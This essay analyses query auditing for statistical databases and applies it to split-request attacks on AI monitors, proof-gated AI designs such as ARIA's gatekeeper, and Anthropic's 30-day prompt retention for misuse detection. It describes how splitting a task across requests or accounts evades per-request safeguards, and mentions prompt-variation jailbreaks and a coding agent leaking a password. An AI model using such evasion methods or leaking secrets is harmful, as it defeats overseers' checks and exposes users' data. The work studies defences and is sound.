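- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ = 300,000, with the row (1, 1, 1, 1, 1);
- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 220,000, with the row (1, 1, 1, 1, 0).

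The difference between the rows is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), which isolates the fifth person, and the difference between the sums is her salary of 80,000. An auditor that has already given out the team average must therefore refuse a query for the average without Dana.

Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, turned this into a general test, which later papers call Audit Expert. It works as follows:

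1. Write the new question as a row of ones and zeros.
2. Add it to the rows for the questions already answered, and simplify them all by row reduction. This is the usual method for solving simultaneous equations, in which one adds multiples of some rows to others until no further simplification is possible.
3. If any simplified row has only one entry that is not zero, refuse the question. Otherwise, answer it and store the simplified rows.

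If the new row reduces to all zeros, the user could already have calculated the answer, so answering does no harm. A question about three of the five people, asked after the team average, would also pass. It would reveal what the other two earn together, but not what either earns alone.

If its assumptions hold, the test refuses exactly those questions that would let the user solve for somebody's salary. No monitor for language models comes close to that accuracy. But the test assumes that salaries could be any number and that the user has no information the auditor lacks. If Dana's four teammates tell each other what they earn, they can work out her salary from the team average alone. An administrator can enter such outside knowledge as extra rows, but only if they know about it.

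The test also needs little storage or computation for a small database. It never stores more than n rows for n employees, however many questions people ask, and comparing a new row with all of them takes roughly n² steps. That is about a million steps per question for 1,000 employees, which a modern computer finishes almost at once, but about a trillion for a million people. Chin and Ozsoyoglu recommended the method for small databases, and Adam and Wortmann thought its computing needs made it impractical for most others. For a company payroll, that objection is much weaker now than it was in 1989.

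Changes to the data cause a more lasting problem. If Dana joins the team in March, someone can ask for the team's total salary in February and again in April, and the difference is her salary if nothing else has changed. The auditor has to treat every changed salary as a new unknown and keep the old one, so its history grows without limit. Shieh and Lin (1999), in *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases*, note that Chin's scheme forbids updates for this reason.

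### Ranges, yes-or-no facts and medians

A user may be able to narrow a value to a small range without being able to solve for it exactly. *Auditing Interval-Based Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2002) gives an example in which products A and C together sold 200 units, and A and B together sold 4,200. Row reduction can't determine the exact sales of any of the three products from these totals. But sales cannot be negative, so A sold at most 200 units and B sold between 4,000 and 4,200.

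To catch this, an auditor has to find the lowest and highest value that each entry could have, given all the answers so far. This can be done in a reasonable time if the entries can take any value within known limits, but doubling the number of records multiplies the work by about 45 with the method Li and colleagues considered, compared with 4 for row reduction. They proved that the problem is NP-hard if the values have to be whole numbers, so no program can solve every case efficiently unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

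The same difficulty arises with yes-or-no facts, even if the auditor cares only about exact disclosure. Suppose the chatbot may tell users how many people in a group received a bonus, and gives three answers:

- one of Ana, Ben and Dana received a bonus;
- one of Ben and Carl did;
- one of Ana and Carl did.

Exactly one of Ana and Carl received a bonus, and the same is true of Ben and Carl, so Ana and Ben either both received one or both didn't. If both had, the first count would be at least two instead of one, so neither did, and Dana must have. Row reduction doesn't detect this disclosure, because the equations have many solutions if a person can receive a fraction of a bonus. The equations come from Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing*, which don't give the unknowns names.

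Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000), in *Auditing Boolean Attributes*, showed that there is probably no efficient general method for auditing such data. An efficient method exists if every question covers a range on one scale, such as everyone aged 30 to 40. With ranges on two scales, such as age and length of service, the problem is NP-hard. These results concern the worst case. For 20 people, a computer can try all of the roughly one million combinations of bonuses. For 50 people there are about a quadrillion, so an auditor would need shortcuts that may not always work.

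Kleinberg and colleagues also offer a cautious approximation. As Shmatikov explains, the auditor answers only while every person has a counterpart who appears in exactly the same questions and has the opposite value. Swapping the two values would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers cannot reveal either one. The rule is safe but refuses some harmless questions.

Other kinds of question need their own tests. Dobkin and colleagues showed that medians can expose individuals too. If seven people all earn different amounts, a user who can ask for the median salary of any five can learn somebody's exact salary with at most 11 questions. A stricter privacy standard can also make auditing much harder. In *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) proved that for some kinds of question, a program can quickly check whether the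 answers leave only one possible value for a person, but checking whether they leave at most two is as hard as the general bonus problem.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

An auditor can reveal a secret by refusing to answer. Shmatikov credits an example of this, adapted here to salaries, to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. Three people in an office earn 180,000 between them, and a user who knows this asks for the highest of their salaries. The auditor looks up the answer, which is 60,000, and refuses to give it because it would reveal that all three earn 60,000. Nobody can earn more than the highest salary, and if anyone earned less, the total would be below 180,000. But no other highest salary would have revealed what any particular person earns, so a user who knows how the auditor works can conclude from the refusal that all three earn 60,000.

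Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013), in *Denials leak information*, call their remedy simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to answer a new question using only that question, the earlier questions and the answers it has given, without looking at the true answer to the new question. Users could run the same program and predict every refusal, so they learn nothing from a refusal.

In the office example, a simulatable auditor has to check every set of salaries that adds up to 180,000. Giving the highest salary would expose one of those sets, so the auditor refuses the question whatever people actually earn. If they earn 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000, it withholds a harmless answer.

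Row reduction for sums already has this property, because it depends only on which people each question covers. When the chatbot refuses to give the average without Dana, the user learns that the question was too close to an earlier one but learns nothing about her pay.

For yes-or-no facts, however, a simulatable auditor that must prevent every exact disclosure would be useless, because it would have to refuse every count, including the first. Any count of bonuses might equal the size of the group, which would reveal that every member received one. An auditor that looked at the true counts and refused only the revealing ones would still leak information. For a first question, the revealing counts are zero and the size of the group, so the user could infer from a refusal that either everyone in the group received a bonus or nobody did.

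An auditor can instead offer a weaker guarantee, that an answer will shift a user's beliefs about someone only slightly. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) designed auditors of this kind for questions about highest and lowest values in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*. Glukhov and colleagues later proposed similar limits on leakage for language models.

### One history for every user

Audit Expert keeps a separate set of rows for each user. If the two questions about Dana's team come from different users, each set contains one harmless row, so the auditor answers both. Adam and Wortmann considered accounting for collusion among users infeasible, which was partly why they called auditing's practical value questionable.

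An operator that cannot rule out collusion can put all users' questions into one history. This stops anyone from getting the second average through another account, but it also denies answers to honest users. If a payroll officer has asked for the team average, a manager who wants to give the other four people a raise can no longer get the average for those four, even if the manager and the officer have never met. If the manager had asked first, the officer would have been refused instead. The refusal is permanent, because the auditor cannot assume that the officer has forgotten the figure or will never share it.

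The auditor can also give only a limited number of new answers. With five salaries, five sums would reveal every salary if none could be calculated from the others, so the auditor can give at most four such sums across all users combined. After that, it can only repeat answers or give ones that users could already calculate.

The order of questions can greatly affect which ones an auditor can answer. Suppose users ask what the first and second employees on a five-person team earn together, then the second and third, the third and fourth, and the fourth and fifth. The auditor can answer all four questions, but it must then refuse to give the team's total, because subtracting the first and third sums from it would reveal the fifth employee's salary. Someone could deliberately ask odd questions like these to make an ordinary one unanswerable. An auditor could try to choose which questions to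 answer so as to release as much information as possible, but Chin and Ozsoyoglu proved that this is NP-complete, another problem with no known efficient solution.

Nabar and colleagues found that an auditor for sums can keep answering with few refusals when the database is large. By the same count as for Dana's team, a company with 1,000 employees could release up to 999 independent sums. How soon the auditor has to refuse depends on what people ask, because it can't answer questions about a team both with and without one member, however large the company is.

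Adding random noise to the answers avoids outright refusals. The best-known standard for this is differential privacy. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's entry, and let M be the program that adds the noise. As *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (2026) defines it, M has to satisfy, for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, changing Dana's salary can make any given answer at most about 10.5% more likely. The payroll officer gets a slightly wrong average instead of none. But the privacy losses add up over repeated questions, so the operator still has to limit the total and hold users who collude to one shared limit.

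### What exact auditing depends on

The auditor can reason exactly about Dana's salary because the payroll is a finite table, the company has listed the salaries as its secrets, and every permitted question translates into a row of ones and zeros. None of these conditions holds for a language model's free-text answers. No table lists everything the model knows with one column for each fact. The forbidden result may be an ability, such as making a weapon, that people can reach through many different combinations of facts. An answer such as "Dana's team is rather better paid than most" can't be translated into a row of ones and zeros. There is also no fixed rule for combining two paragraphs, as there is for two sums, because what follows from them depends on the reader's knowledge and reasoning.

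Even a formal query language can be too expressive to audit fully. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) discusses a database that adds noise to its answers. A user can average the noise away by repeating a question, so the database might store its answer and reuse it. But the user can then rephrase the question, and in a sufficiently rich language no algorithm can always tell whether two queries mean the same thing. Ordinary English is much less constrained than any query language.

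The salary chatbot could still use an exact auditor if it had to get every figure through a formal query to the payroll database. The auditor would check those queries and could ignore how the user worded the request. But it would protect only the payroll database. If the chatbot had also read Dana's employment contract, it could disclose her salary without sending a query.

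## What split requests mean for proof-gated AI

A query auditor gives an answer only after checking that it is safe to give. Some researchers want a similar gate in front of AI systems much more powerful than a payroll chatbot. In a proof-gated design, an AI's output or action takes effect only after a simple program has verified an accompanying proof that it meets a written specification. Nobody has to trust the AI, because even a very clever system cannot produce a valid proof of something false. But each proof covers only what its specification covers, and a specification for single outputs doesn't cover what people can do with several together.

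### World model, specification and verifier

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that society should demand safety proofs for the actions that powerful AI systems recommend, even if nobody understands how the systems work. Proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check. One program that checks proofs across ordinary mathematics is only 300 lines long. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed building such checkers into secure hardware, so that a chip would not run a program, or a drone would not fly, without a valid proof.

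*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) grouped this proposal with several related ones and described the three parts they share. Suppose an AI controls a 100 megawatt-hour (MWh) battery that supports a power grid, and the battery's operators want to keep at least 40 MWh in reserve.

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. Here, a command to release 10 MWh lowers the charge by 10.
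- The specification defines which effects are acceptable. Here, the charge must never fall below 40.
- The verifier establishes whether the AI meets the specification, provided that the world behaves as the model predicts.

Without a world model, a specification can only relate the AI's inputs to its outputs. It might forbid any command that releases more than 10 MWh from a battery, but ten permitted commands could still empty it. A world model lets the specification cover the combined effect of the commands.

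In the formal version, O is the set of things the AI can observe, A is the set of actions it can take, and S is the set of states the world can be in. Then

- the AI's policy, π : (O × A)\* × O → Δ(A), chooses an action, possibly at random, on the basis of everything the AI has observed and done so far;
- the world model, m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)), gives the possible probabilities of what will happen next, and of what the AI will observe, after each action in each state;
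- the specification, ψ : Π × M → [0, 1], gives the whole policy a score in a given world model.

The verifier calculates or estimates the score, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range. The world model may give a set of probabilities instead of one, which is useful for human behaviour because nobody can predict it precisely. The model can leave open what a person will do, and the verifier then has to show that the specification holds whatever the person does.

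This definition doesn't limit a proof to one output at a time. A gate that checks each output separately is only one design that fits the definition, though a natural one for a service that answers questions.

### ARIA's gatekeeper programme

The British research agency ARIA set out to build such a gate. Dalrymple (2024) called it a gatekeeper in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original plan. The gatekeeper would be an AI that models the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits, for example while it balances an electricity grid. In ordinary safety tests, an evaluator samples a model's answers and asks whether each one is unsafe. Dalrymple wanted to ask whether a *trajectory* is unsafe, meaning the whole course of events in the place where the AI works. He also objected that ordinary tests miss the complicated ways users combine calls to a model, which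 is close to the problem of split requests.

In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to fund a team that would train specialised AI systems, because general-purpose models were gaining the necessary abilities faster than expected, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that £18 million meant for that work went to tools for writing and checking proofs instead. She also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use.

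### Two correct proofs and one disclosed salary

Suppose the salary chatbot has a proof gate whose specification is that an answer must not reveal what Dana earns. To prove that an answer meets the specification, the chatbot can describe an alternative payroll in which Dana earns something else but the answer is the same. The checker only has to calculate the answer for that payroll and confirm that it matches.

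| | Team total | Total for the other four | Dana's salary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real payroll | 300,000 | 220,000 | 80,000 |
| Proof for the team average | 300,000 | 221,000 | 79,000 |
| Proof for the average without Dana | 299,000 | 220,000 | 79,000 |

Both proofs are correct. If Dana earned 1,000 less and a colleague earned 1,000 more, the team average would be the same. The average without Dana would be the same whatever she earned. But each proof's alternative payroll contradicts the other answer, so anyone with both answers can rule out both alternatives.

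The gap is a matter of logic. Let x be the payroll, and let fᵢ(x) be the answer to question i. The gate has proved that

for every i, there is a payroll x′ with a different salary for Dana and fᵢ(x′) = fᵢ(x).

To protect her from someone who holds all the answers, it would have to prove that

there is a *single* payroll x′ with a different salary for Dana and fᵢ(x′) = fᵢ(x) for every i.

The first statement does not imply the second, and in this case the second is false. A better prover would not help, since a false statement has no proof. The checker and the model of the payroll contain no errors. The same problem arises whenever a specification covers one output but the harm depends on the same party having several outputs.

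Logic alone is enough to establish this gap, but not to show how often it would matter in practice. The studies by Brown and colleagues, Sun and colleagues and others tested refusals, classifiers and monitors, which can all make mistakes that a proof gate would not. Ammann's account of the ARIA programme reports no test of a proof gate against split requests. The closest evidence she gives comes from a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. That is good evidence that proofs can keep intruders out, but the testers were trying to make the software break its specification, which someone who splits a task doesn't need to do.

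Proofs might even make the pieces more useful to an attacker. In Sun and colleagues' main experiment, the pieces were requests for programming functions, each with an innocent use. Such a function could pass a gate that released code only with a proof that it worked as described and had no security flaws, and the attacker would then receive the function with that guarantee.

Tegmark and Omohundro write that their approach "can also eliminate misuse", because no malicious user could coax an AI into doing something harmful "that it provably cannot do". That reason is true almost by definition, but it doesn't support so broad a claim. In the salary case, the chatbot never does what the gate forbids, because the user does the harmful step by hand.

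### Defining harm and linking requests

To guard against split requests, a designer has to specify which combinations of outputs are harmful and know which outputs will be combined. A company protecting salaries can easily list its secrets, but it is hard to know which outputs will be combined if anyone can open another account. That problem is mostly solved for a biologist who has proved her identity and uses a single account, but nobody can write a formula for which facts, taken together, would enable her to make something dangerous.

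Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to define. They say that specifying that a chatbot must never give "harmful" advice would require a very detailed world model, because the effect of advice depends on many facts about the world. The specification could instead forbid advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs. A simpler substitute for harm might work in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimises for it.

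They do offer a starting point. In their definition, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose the default is that nobody knows Dana's salary. If the chatbot had refused either question, the salary would have stayed secret, so each answer counts as a cause of the harm, and the definition handles combined harm well. But the gate needs information that the same person already has the first answer to apply the definition before giving the second. The definition also requires someone to assign a value to every outcome, and Dalrymple and colleagues call covering all this in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

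Critics doubt that anyone can build the necessary models of biology. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that a prover would also need accurate data about starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likens one such proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

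Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world. They add that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to check its plans. This last argument is reasonable for an AI that acts alone, but much weaker for misuse. A person who combines an AI's answers doesn't need an accurate model of the world, because they can try repeatedly and need to succeed only once.

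### Including earlier answers in the specification

The specification could require each answer to be safe when combined with all earlier answers. After the second question, the gate would search for a single alternative payroll that fits both answers, find none, and refuse. For sums over a fixed table, this is exact query auditing with a proof added.

Dalrymple and colleagues' framework lets the policy depend on the whole history, and a specification can include hyperproperties, which compare several possible runs of a system. Secrecy is a hyperproperty because whether the chatbot's answers reveal Dana's salary depends on what it would have answered if she earned a different amount.

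Keeping a history also makes checking more work. Tegmark and Omohundro expect proof checks to cause little delay, because an operating system could record which programs it had already checked. This works because a program's proof stays valid, but a verdict on an answer can change depending on which answers the user has already received, so it can't be reused in the same way.

The larger problem is deciding whose earlier answers to count. If the rule is that no *person* may work out a salary, the world model has to describe which accounts belong to which people. If the model treats every account as belonging to a different person and excludes sharing answers, the gate would prove both answers safe. But those proofs wouldn't protect the salary if one colleague had opened both accounts.

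The model could instead leave open who is behind each account, as it can with other human behaviour. The verifier would then have to consider every possible grouping of the accounts. An extra answer can never make a secret safer, so the worst case is always that one person holds all the answers. A gate that guards against this case has to keep one history for all users, so it refuses the manager's request because of what the payroll officer asked.

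A proof doesn't remove this choice, because Sun and colleagues' theorem covers any defence that has to decide from the same record. But a written world model at least lets an outside auditor see which choice the provider has made, and Dalrymple and colleagues rightly count this openness as an advantage. If a provider's guarantee assumes that its customers never share information with each other, a regulator could read that assumption and reject it.

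One might hope to put a number on the uncertainty instead. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for this. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.1%, the guarantee is about 90% over 100 requests but only 37% over 1,000. The provider would also have to justify its value of ε. If it set ε to the share of ordinary customers who secretly run two accounts, the guarantee would not hold against an attacker, who opens the second account on purpose.

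### When the state of the world holds the history

The gate on the battery checks whether the present charge, minus the amount requested, is at least 40 MWh. It needs no record of past commands because the charge already reflects them. Starting from a full battery, it allows six commands of 10 MWh each and refuses the seventh. The result is the same whether one person sends all seven or seven people send one each, because every command draws on the same battery.

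This works by induction. Let K be the set of safe states. If the system starts in K, and the gate permits an action only when every next state the world model allows is also in K, the system never leaves K, however long the sequence of actions. Checking one step at a time is enough here because the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

Verified software can also withstand split attacks. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. If a proof of this covers every possible sequence of messages, splitting an attack across a thousand messages doesn't help the attacker. ARIA's leading idea in 2025 for demonstrating its tools was a formally verified firewall, which would suit this approach well.

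For a chatbot, the state that matters is what each person knows. In the notation above, that knowledge is part of S, the state of the world, but the gate has only its observations, O. S is different when one colleague has both averages than when two strangers have one each, but O is the same in both cases. A meter can measure a battery's charge, but the gate has no equivalent way to check what someone has written on an envelope.

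Even in physical systems, separate proofs may not be enough when several gates share a resource. Suppose two batteries feed a power line that can carry 100 megawatts, and each battery has its own gate with a proof that the battery never sends more than 100. If both send 80, the line is overloaded, although each proof is correct. Engineers who verify systems in parts handle this with contracts between the components. A contract might limit each battery to 50 megawatts, which keeps the line safe as long as both comply, but then one battery cannot use the line's spare capacity while the other is idle. Two companies whose chatbots draw on the same payroll could similarly divide up the permitted questions, but they would have to agree on the division in advance.

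### Allowing only narrow outputs

A gate also doesn't need a history of requests if everything it could ever release is safe in combination. Suppose every employee belongs to exactly one team, every team has several members, and the chatbot may give only the average salary for a whole team. Nobody can work out an individual salary from the complete list of averages, so nobody can from part of it. The gate doesn't need to know who is asking, either. It always gives the payroll officer the team average, and it never gives anyone the average for the team without Dana.

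This is the most dependable remedy, but it permanently removes the manager's honest question from the list. The list also has to remain safe when someone joins or leaves a team.

ARIA's original applications had outputs of this narrow kind, such as delivery routes, demand forecasts or instructions to a power grid. A delivery route is much easier to specify than a conversation, and it gives little help to an attacker who wants technical advice. But narrow outputs can still be unsafe in combination. Suppose an AI draws up staff schedules at the lowest wage cost. A user tells it that a temporary worker is available at a certain wage and sees whether it schedules the temp or an employee named Dana. The choice shows which of them costs less. If Dana's salary could be in any of 16 pay bands, the user can find the right one with four such schedules, changing the temp's wage each time. Each schedule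 might come with a valid proof that it obeys labour law and costs as little as possible.

To rule this out, the designer would have to show that all the schedules together reveal too little, including schedules for situations users invent. This is feasible if the inputs come from the company's own records, but much harder if users can enter anything.

The restriction also limits what the AI can be used for. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the researchers behind the 2024 position paper, asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be left if the approach means using such systems only where formal verification is possible.

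Dalrymple's original plan includes a relevant target, though not an estimate. He thought gated systems would have to deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way for countries and companies to agree to use the most powerful AI only behind such gates. A programme could meet that target with power grids and supply chains alone, which would leave most of the value of AI, presumably including general question answering, outside the gate. Companies would then have a strong incentive to keep selling those ungated services.

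### Controlling what people do with the outputs

Tegmark and Omohundro consider a terrorist group that wants to use AI to create and spread a virus, and they put a barrier at every stage. The AI that designs molecules would release only designs it could prove safe for humans. Chips would run only certified programs, and factories would sell only chips that enforced this. Machines that make DNA would require a safety proof before they started, and drones would require one before they took off.

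A later gate can catch what an earlier one missed, because it may receive the assembled result. If someone combines harmless-looking answers from several accounts into one dangerous design, a manufacturing machine can check the whole design without anyone having to link the requests behind it. This seems the most promising of the four replies for physical harm that depends on scarce equipment.

Proof-gating depends on almost everyone taking part. Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global standard under which powerful hardware runs only programs with proofs, and that standard would have to reach the makers of chips, laboratory machines and drones. People could still get round the system by using a machine without a checker, for as long as that machine works. Designers would also still have to define harm, since a proof that a molecule is safe for humans needs the model of biology that Dickson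 and Hatfield-Dodds think is out of reach. A more modest rule, such as requiring proof that a machine cannot make anything on a fixed list of pathogens, is much easier to write but protects only against what is on the list.

A later gate may also make the mistake of judging each request separately. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, an AI screens orders for genetic material by verifying that the risk from "a given sequence" is below a cautious limit. A specification like this assesses orders one at a time, as a per-query safeguard does with questions, so its designers would also have to consider the combined risk of several orders.

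Some harm needs no equipment. Once the colleague has both averages, no machine can stop him from working out Dana's salary. The same is true of any misuse in which the knowledge itself is the harm, or in which the remaining steps use only ordinary tools. An employer could forbid staff to combine the figures and penalize those who do, but Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that makes a violation physically impossible.

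### What the designers were trying to protect

The designers of these systems could fairly object that they never meant to guard a chatbot's answers. Tegmark and Omohundro write that an AI's computations endanger people only through the harmful actions that result, and they begin with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories. Dalrymple's plan focused on harm that might come from *within* the system the AI controls, and it favoured applications that scientists already understand well and whose behaviour is predictable in principle. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes guardrails "for a given application", such as an electricity grid or a clinical trial.

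Guaranteed Safe AI was also aimed mainly at a different danger. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* places the approach at the point when AI systems may no longer be safe to interact with directly, because they might model and exploit human psychology. The gate would then protect people from the AI. In a decomposition attack, the danger comes from the person making the requests, even if the AI is well behaved.

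This answer works well for the power grid, where the battery's charge and the line's load already reflect the combined effect of people's commands. It is weaker for the proposals as a whole. Tegmark and Omohundro promised to eliminate misuse, including by people who reach an AI through a company's programming interface. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that diagnoses diseases and gives medical advice, with a specification that requires precise diagnoses and effective treatments. A gate could check each piece of advice against that specification without considering what else the same person had asked.

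AI agents are an intermediate case. If an agent works out Dana's salary and prints it in the staff newsletter, it combines the figures inside the system, so a gate on its actions could require a proof about the whole run, including publication. For an agent that writes only to places its operator controls, the world model could include everything the agent has read and written. If the agent can also message outsiders, the gate again has to account for what the recipients already know. Containing AI agents is one aim of ARIA's newly funded projects.

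## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and the costs of keeping request histories

A monitor or auditor can compare a new request with earlier ones only if someone has kept them. Many businesses that use AI models had zero data retention (ZDR) contracts, which ruled out keeping requests. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering those terms for its strongest models, so its monitors could search a month of past requests. Enough customers objected that in September it restored the old terms for some of them, at least temporarily.

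### What the rule required

The rule took effect on 9 June 2026, with the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company would keep every prompt and answer for 30 days, on its own services and on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The rule also covers later models of similar ability. By November, Anthropic listed three versions each of Fable and Mythos as "Covered Models".

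Only organisations with ZDR had to change anything, because Anthropic already kept the conversations of people on its consumer plans and of businesses on standard terms. Organisations with ZDR did not lose it automatically. An administrator had to switch on retention for a workspace before anyone there could use the new models, and the organisation's other workspaces kept their old terms. In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), the research firm Forrester told clients that the rule overrode negotiated agreements and allowed no opt-out. That is right in the sense that a customer could not use the new models under a ZDR agreement.

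Anthropic's reason for the rule was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One of its examples is a jailbreak in which the attacker tries hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. This does little to justify keeping data for a month, since software can send hundreds of variations in an afternoon. Anthropic's other examples, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, justify it better because such campaigns can last longer.

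*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports another reason, which the company gave in September. Some misuse had involved credentials stolen from business customers, and Anthropic found this misuse difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. This helps explain why the rule applied to banks and law firms with no interest in hacking, since a thief who uses a bank's credentials looks like the bank and benefits from every check the bank has passed.

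### Who can read the data, and what outlasts the 30 days

Under the June version of the rule, Anthropic's staff could open a conversation only if its systems had flagged it for "potential serious harm" or if the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations, using tools that prevented them from copying or exporting the text. A log they could not alter recorded each time they opened a conversation. Anthropic promised to delete everything after 30 days, except data that was part of a safety investigation or that the law required it to keep. It also promised not to train models on the data, according to Forrester.

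The current version, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is worded more loosely. The threshold for human review is now "potential harm", without "serious", and a flag is only one example of what can prompt it. The sentence about tools that prevent copying is gone. Anthropic may also now keep anything its automated systems have flagged, whether or not anybody investigates. It still calls these cases rare, and the new text may just describe the same practice more accurately. But the company's list of covered models still refers to safety investigations and gives 30 days as a *minimum*, so the two pages may be inconsistent.

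Hale (2026) reported in *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* that Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years. A conversation that a classifier flags may therefore be stored well beyond 30 days.

### Microsoft and other customers object

Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 almost at once. Kanchwala's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the block applied to the internal version of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and that staff could still use other Claude models with zero data retention (ZDR). According to IT之家's *消息称因数据留存新规，微软限制员工使用Claude Fable 5 AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news report based on The Verge's sources, Microsoft's lawyers were still studying the retention terms and had not approved the model for internal use. Microsoft was meanwhile offering Fable 5 to its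 own paying customers, which is consistent with restricting its staff, since each customer can decide what to do with its own secrets.

Banks, healthcare providers and law firms had similar difficulties, according to Willing. Anthropic discussed the rule with more than 100 business customers and concluded that they generally understood its purpose but many "found it difficult to use models with data retention". In September it announced a system that would keep the monitoring data in storage the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers may use Fable with ZDR.

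The 30-day rule remains the default, as The Stack's *new anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* predicted in August, despite Willing's headline that Anthropic is dropping the requirement. The exemption is temporary and excludes the Mythos models. It covers only a customer's internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it, for instance after misuse. The classifiers that check requests as they arrive still apply to everyone. Under the exemption, Anthropic gives up the chance to go back and compare one stored conversation with another.

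This concession makes sense if the exempt customers are well-known companies whose staff have little reason to attack anyone. It fits less well with the argument about stolen credentials, because someone who steals an exempt company's credentials also gets its exemption, and Anthropic said it struggled to detect such cases without monitoring.

### What thieves can take

The best recent evidence on prompt theft comes from an experiment by the security company Dragos. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), by the company's chief research officer, describes how his team planted bait in about two million prompts and discovered break-ins at three AI providers. Each prompt contained a web link and a set of credentials that appeared nowhere else, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service. If anybody used a key, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read and which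 route the prompt had taken. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that they traced about 2,000 routes.

The experiment ran from July to November 2026. According to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), none of the three providers knew of its breach until Dragos reported it. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. They tried some of the stolen keys within hours. Real customers' requests were passing through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly have those too.

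In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR setting, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). A provider has to read a prompt to answer it, and an intruder inside the system can copy it then. Some providers also seem to have ignored the setting. Systems at one Chinese AI laboratory opened the links in about two thirds of the prompts that Dragos had marked as ZDR or "no data collection". MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, later explained that its own security monitoring had extracted links from such requests and stored them in its logs.

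OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests to many different hosts, responded by removing three hosts and withdrawing ZDR status from 125 of the services it offered, some only as a precaution (*Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, 2026).

These findings weaken the case for ZDR as a protection against theft, but they do not show that storing prompts adds no risk. An intruder who spends an hour copying a complete 30-day store gets 720 hours of prompts, including some from customers who stopped using the service weeks ago, while an hour of watching live traffic yields only that hour's prompts. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that Together AI, another host, had saved samples of customers' requests for testing, and that one of its AI agents accidentally published a password to the collection. TrustList's *Together AI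 says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that an outsider downloaded the samples and tried out secrets found in them.

Neither case involved Anthropic, whose encryption and access controls may be much better than those of the hosts that Dragos caught. The experiment also cannot show how often theft happens, because the bait reveals only thieves who use the keys they find. It would miss someone who stole prompts to read a rival's business plans and left the keys alone.

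A history of requests is also unusually valuable to steal because it can contain all the parts of a split task. If the payroll officer and the manager each ask one of the questions about Dana's team, neither learns what she earns. But the stored history contains both answers, so anyone who copies it can subtract one from the other to find her salary. The provider has to bring the parts together to detect a split task, which also lets a thief find them in one place.

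### When a court suspends deletion

A court can override a provider's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles without permission, and wanted to know what ChatGPT had told users. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new conversations ended on 26 September.

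Stored conversations can also end up being disclosed. In November 2025 the same judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Almost none of the people who wrote them can have had any connection to the lawsuit.

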